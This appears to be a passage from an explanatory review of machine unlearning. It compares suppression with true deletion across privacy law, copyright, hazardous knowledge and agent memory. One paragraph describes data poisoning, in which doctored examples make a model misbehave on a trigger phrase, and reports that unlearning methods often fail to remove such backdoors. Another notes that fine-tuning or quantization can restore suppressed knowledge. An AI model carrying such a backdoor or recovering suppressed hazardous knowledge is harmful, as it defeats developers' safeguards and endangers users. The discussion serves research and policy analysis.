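Researchers could help settle this by repeating the test with α at 1, amplifying random features by the same amount, or testing a network trained from scratch without any birds. The paper reports none of these controls, though it does warn that sparse autoencoders can find apparent features even in networks with random weights. The study is good evidence that usable features can remain even when accuracy is zero, but weak evidence about which methods remove the influence of the forget set.

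### The limits of what a test can observe

A test can also miss a real deletion. Luo and colleagues retrained image classifiers without a chosen picture, which guaranteed its deletion, but their test often failed to detect this at the permitted rate of false alarms. For 7.8 per cent of the pictures, the test detected the deletion only when it used a wider range of the network's internal signals.

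The kind of data a tester records can matter more than the amount. In their task with 256 coloured shapes, Luo and colleagues took 1,020 outputs from each retrained model and found that counting each combination of colour and shape identified every deletion, while counting colours and shapes separately did not reliably identify any. Removing the red triangle makes red less common, but so does removing the red circle, so a tester cannot tell from the colour counts which one was removed.

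They also calculate how many numbers a test must record. Suppose it computes a score for each of n items as a weighted sum of d numbers. The score should be high when that item is deleted, and deleting any other item should produce at most a fraction ρ of that score. Then

d ≥ n / (1 + (n − 1) × ρ²)

With 256 items and ρ at 0.1, the test must record at least 73 numbers. If other deletions must not affect the score at all, it must record 256 numbers. A test that records too few will fail to distinguish some deletions from others, however well the unlearning worked.

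When a request covers several items, a score may also be high when only some of them have been deleted. Luo and colleagues studied requests to delete two items out of 16. When they compared each request only with deletions of unrelated pairs, the best possible scoring rule kept false scores to 14 per cent of the true score. The figure rose to 43 per cent when they included cases in which only one of the two requested items had been deleted. A company that had erased only one of two records could therefore pass a test that had never been tried on partial deletions.

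## For which purposes is suppression enough?

How strict a test needs to be depends on what the developer has promised. If a company promises that its chatbot will not repeat someone's home address, asking for the address in many different ways may be a sufficient test. If the company says it has erased the address, it needs evidence that the address is no longer in the model. Researchers call both suppression and erasure "unlearning", so it is often unclear which one a method is meant to achieve.

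### The dispute over the word "unlearning"

Yoon and colleagues want to reserve the term "unlearning" for deleting a precisely specified forget set, judged against a model retrained without that set. They sort most other work called unlearning into five groups, which can overlap.

| Aim | Example |
|---|---|
| Make certain outputs less likely | Gradient ascent, NPO |
| Scramble the internal signals for a topic | RMU |
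| Replace one answer with another | Fine-tuning on altered facts |
| Train the model to decline | Replies such as "I don't know" |
| Intervene while the model runs | Output filters, subtracting another model's logits |

None of these ensures that the knowledge is gone, so all five count as suppression. Yoon and colleagues consider them useful but think they serve a different kind of goal from deletion. For deletion, the forget set determines what the result should be. For a request to "forget Stephen King", someone has to choose a policy, for example on whether the request covers only the author's life or also his novels and the films based on them.

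The usage they object to is still common. *LACUNA* (2026), a testbed for unlearning methods, defines success mainly by outputs. The model's answer to a forget prompt should differ substantially from the unwanted one, even when the prompt is reworded, while its other answers stay similar. Suppose a developer removes one news article, but ten others in the training data report the same fact. A model retrained without that article would still state the fact, which is correct under Yoon and colleagues' definition but a failure under *LACUNA*'s. Refusing to answer would count as success under *LACUNA*'s definition but not under Yoon and colleagues'.

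The same test can also support different claims. The TOFU benchmark comes with a retrained model for comparison, but Yoon and colleagues found that several later papers left out this comparison and counted wrong answers as successful forgetting.

### Skills that outlast the data

The strongest case for distinguishing suppression from deletion involves derived capabilities, which are skills or habits that a model learns from the forget set and can use beyond its examples. In the earlier example of a model trained without permission on another company's mathematical reasoning, suppose the model solves 60 per cent of new problems and one retrained without that data would solve 50 per cent. Blocking the original problems leaves the score on new ones at 60 per cent. Deletion should lower it to 50 per cent, and a score of 40 per cent would mean the method had removed too much.

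To detect this, testers need problems that were not in the forget set, and a retrained model or a reasonable substitute. Yoon and colleagues distinguish such a test from the usual check that a model has kept its general abilities. A high score is desirable on the usual check, but here it may mean that the forget set still influences the model.

Another example is data poisoning, in which an attacker adds doctored examples to the training data so that the model misbehaves later, perhaps whenever it sees a certain phrase. The harm comes from this misbehaviour, so it hardly matters whether the model can recite the examples. Yoon and colleagues cite experiments in which the forget set consisted entirely of poisoned examples and existing unlearning methods often failed to remove the behaviour.

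### When retraining is the wrong standard

Many people who ask for unlearning care about what a model does, and retraining guarantees little about that. Bogen and colleagues describe a model retrained without one person's records. When a user enters that person's address and demographic details, the model infers a health condition from what it learned about similar people, revealing something private even though the deletion was perfect.

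Common methods may also be unable to match a retrained model. *On the Impossibility of Retrain Equivalence in Machine Unlearning* (2025) reports that models trained on the same data in different orders diverge within a few unlearning steps. A method that ignores training order therefore cannot guarantee a match for every model.

Yoon and colleagues agree that controlling outputs is often sufficient, but argue that the difficulty of a goal does not justify using its name for an easier one. Developers who cannot retrain could compare their model with a substitute, such as a copy saved before the forget set entered training, and state what that comparison leaves out. Yoon and colleagues would accept "unlearning" as a general term if qualifiers such as "data" and "behaviour" made clear what counts as evidence.

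After that concession, the choice of word matters much less than whether the evidence supports the promised guarantee. The table lists some common purposes and the guarantee each one needs.

| Purpose | What the developer should be able to show | Is suppression enough? |
|---|---|---|
| Erasing personal data | The data is gone, or nobody is reasonably likely to recover it | Sometimes, if retraining would be disproportionate |
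| Respecting copyright | Outputs do not copy protected expression | Often, if the complaint is about outputs |
| Hazardous knowledge, hosted model | Users cannot obtain it through the service | As one safeguard among several |
| Hazardous knowledge, openly released model | Restoring it is about as hard as teaching it from scratch | No |
| Outdated facts | The current fact is the default and the old one is available when relevant | Yes, and it is better than deletion |

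### Erasing personal data

Article 17 of the European Union's *General Data Protection Regulation* (2016), or GDPR, lets people demand that an organisation erase their personal data without undue delay. One of several grounds must apply, such as withdrawn consent or unlawful use of the data. Exceptions include freedom of expression and research that erasure would seriously impair. The article does not mention trained models, so regulators have had to decide when a model itself contains personal data.

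The European Data Protection Board's *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024) treats a model trained on personal data as anonymous only if the chance of extracting that data, or obtaining it through questions, is insignificant. The assessment must consider every means that someone is reasonably likely to use. A model with suppressed but easily recoverable data would probably fail this test, especially if outsiders could download and fine-tune it.

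The opinion lists output filters and attempts to "remove or suppress personal data" among extra safeguards that may count in a developer's favour. It distinguishes these safeguards from what the law already requires, so it does not establish that suppression satisfies a duty to erase. If a developer has used data unlawfully, authorities can order it to erase part of the data set or, if that is impossible, the whole data set or the model. They must consider whether the order is proportionate, including its cost and technical feasibility.

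In *Ensuring and facilitating the exercise of data subjects’ rights* (2026), the French data protection authority, the CNIL, calls retraining the most effective remedy and lets developers handle several requests in one run. Developers normally have one month to respond, or three in complex cases, and can use filters until the next run. If retraining would be disproportionate, filters can replace it, provided the developer shows that people cannot get around them. The CNIL prefers general rules that mask personal data over a blacklist, which it warns could reveal who is on it.

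In one of the CNIL's examples, a developer may in principle refuse a public figure's request to be removed from a large language model that accurately describes their public roles, because retraining is so expensive. In another, an insurance model reveals the financial settlement of someone's claim, and its developer must in principle offer a solution. The CNIL adds that if unlearning techniques improve, developers could have to grant requests that they can refuse today.

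*ChatGPT provides false information about people, and OpenAI can't correct it* (2024) describes a complaint that the privacy campaign group noyb made on behalf of a public figure whose date of birth ChatGPT repeatedly got wrong. According to noyb, OpenAI said it could not correct the date but could filter prompts containing the person's name, which would block all information about them. The group made a second complaint, described in *AI hallucinations* (2025), after ChatGPT falsely told a Norwegian man that he had murdered two of his children. In that complaint, noyb argues that hiding false data is not enough, because the GDPR also covers data that a company processes internally.

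That argument comes from one side of a dispute, and the deletion standard fits the second case poorly. Shankar and colleagues point out that such invented claims do not come from any specific training example. There may be no forget set to remove, and a retrained model could invent the story again. noyb itself asked the Norwegian authority to order OpenAI to fine-tune the model, which would normally only suppress the claim.

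Court rulings offer little guidance so far. Bogen and colleagues cite a 2019 ruling by the EU's highest court that Google should hide certain search results in EU countries, without necessarily deleting the underlying data. In March 2026, a court in Rome annulled a 15-million-euro fine on OpenAI. The Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026) calls this the only final GDPR enforcement decision about ChatGPT's launch period. The fine concerned matters such as the legal basis for training, so it might not have settled whether blocking is enough even if the court had upheld it.

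The right remedy depends on why a person wants their data removed. Someone who never agreed to its use objects to the training itself, which blocking outputs does not address. If the person fears exposure, the developer needs to control the model's outputs, and deletion alone does not do that. A cautious developer would delete the record from the training data and filter outputs until the model is retrained without it.

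### Copyright

Shankar and colleagues consider suppression sufficient for copyright under standard conditions, because the usual threat is that someone gets a model to reproduce a protected text. Bogen and colleagues explain that US courts ask whether an output is "substantially similar" to the original expression. They think courts are less likely to accept a fair use defense for an output that is substantially similar than for the copying involved in training.

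Deleting the original works may not prevent similar outputs. CommonCanvas, an image generator trained only on pictures with Creative Commons licences, can draw a recognisable Mickey Mouse. Its training data contained no unlicensed copies of Mickey Mouse images, but it included people's own photographs, some from Disney theme parks. An output filter could catch a generated Mickey Mouse, but no formula defines substantial similarity, and a broad filter would also block lawful parodies.

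Suppression is not enough if the dispute is about the training itself. A court that found the copying done for training unlawful could order a remedy that applies to the model as well as its outputs.

### Hazardous knowledge

Shankar and colleagues list true forgetting as the minimum defence against the misuse of hazardous knowledge, but no method in their survey reached that level. Even a model that perfectly matched one retrained without dangerous papers might not be safe. Bogen and colleagues note that someone could derive formulas for toxic molecules from a high-school chemistry curriculum, so the retrained model might still work out those formulas. A more useful standard is how much effort people with access to the model would need to recover the knowledge.

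Users of a hosted model can send it prompts but cannot access its weights. The company hosting it can filter questions and answers, and fix weaknesses as it finds them. Shankar and colleagues consider suppression sufficient in this setting against casual attempts to extract knowledge, but not against a determined attacker who searches systematically for prompts that work. If the company lets customers fine-tune the model, it also needs to test how quickly fine-tuning restores the suppressed knowledge.

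Once a developer has released the weights, whoever runs the model decides whether to use a filter. Even routine processing can weaken suppression. Yoon and colleagues cite evidence that quantization, which stores weights less precisely to save memory, can bring back information that a model seemed to have forgotten.

An openly released model should be about as hard to teach the dangerous material as one that never learned it. Data filtering aims for this directly, and removable modules nearly matched filtering in small models. With a removable module, though, the developer would have to delete it before release rather than switch it off.

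### Outdated facts in an agent's memory

There is less reason to suppress an outdated fact permanently, because nobody needs to be kept from it. This is clearest in AI agents, programs that use a language model to carry out multi-step tasks. Many agents keep notes in a database outside the model. *Deep Research* (Shi, Chen et al., 2025), a survey of agents that investigate questions, treats updating and forgetting as separate parts of managing this memory.

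Some memory systems handle an update by marking the old entry as invalid while keeping it. Suppose a user moves from Lyon to Oslo:

| Entry | True from | True until |
|---|---|---|
| The user lives in Lyon | May 2022 | March 2026 |
| The user lives in Oslo | March 2026 | No end date |

When the user asks for a train home, the agent searches only entries without an end date and finds Oslo. When the user asks for help with a 2024 tax form, the agent searches by that year and finds Lyon. The end date works like a gate that opens or closes depending on the question, but unlike a gate inside a neural network, it affects only one fact.

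Reversibility also protects against mistaken updates. If it turned out that the user had gone to Oslo only for a month's work, the agent could remove the end date from the Lyon entry and correct the Oslo entry. If it had deleted the Lyon entry, it would have to ask for the address again. Matching a model that had never known the old address would be the wrong goal here.

The same feature becomes a problem if the user asks the agent to erase the Lyon address. The invalid entry still contains it, and Xu and colleagues warn that information can also survive in search indexes, caches and summaries. They propose that an erasure should pass only if

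V(p, a, h) ≤ ε(p)

for every path p by which the information could resurface, every kind of access a and every time h in the test. V measures the remaining influence, and ε is the most that the developer has agreed to allow on that path. The system must also keep its other abilities and leave unrelated information largely unchanged.

The developer has 12 results to check, covering three paths (the entry, the index and a summary), two kinds of access and two test dates. If any one of them fails, the whole erasure fails. Testing on a later date matters because the agent might rebuild its index from an old summary and bring the address back.
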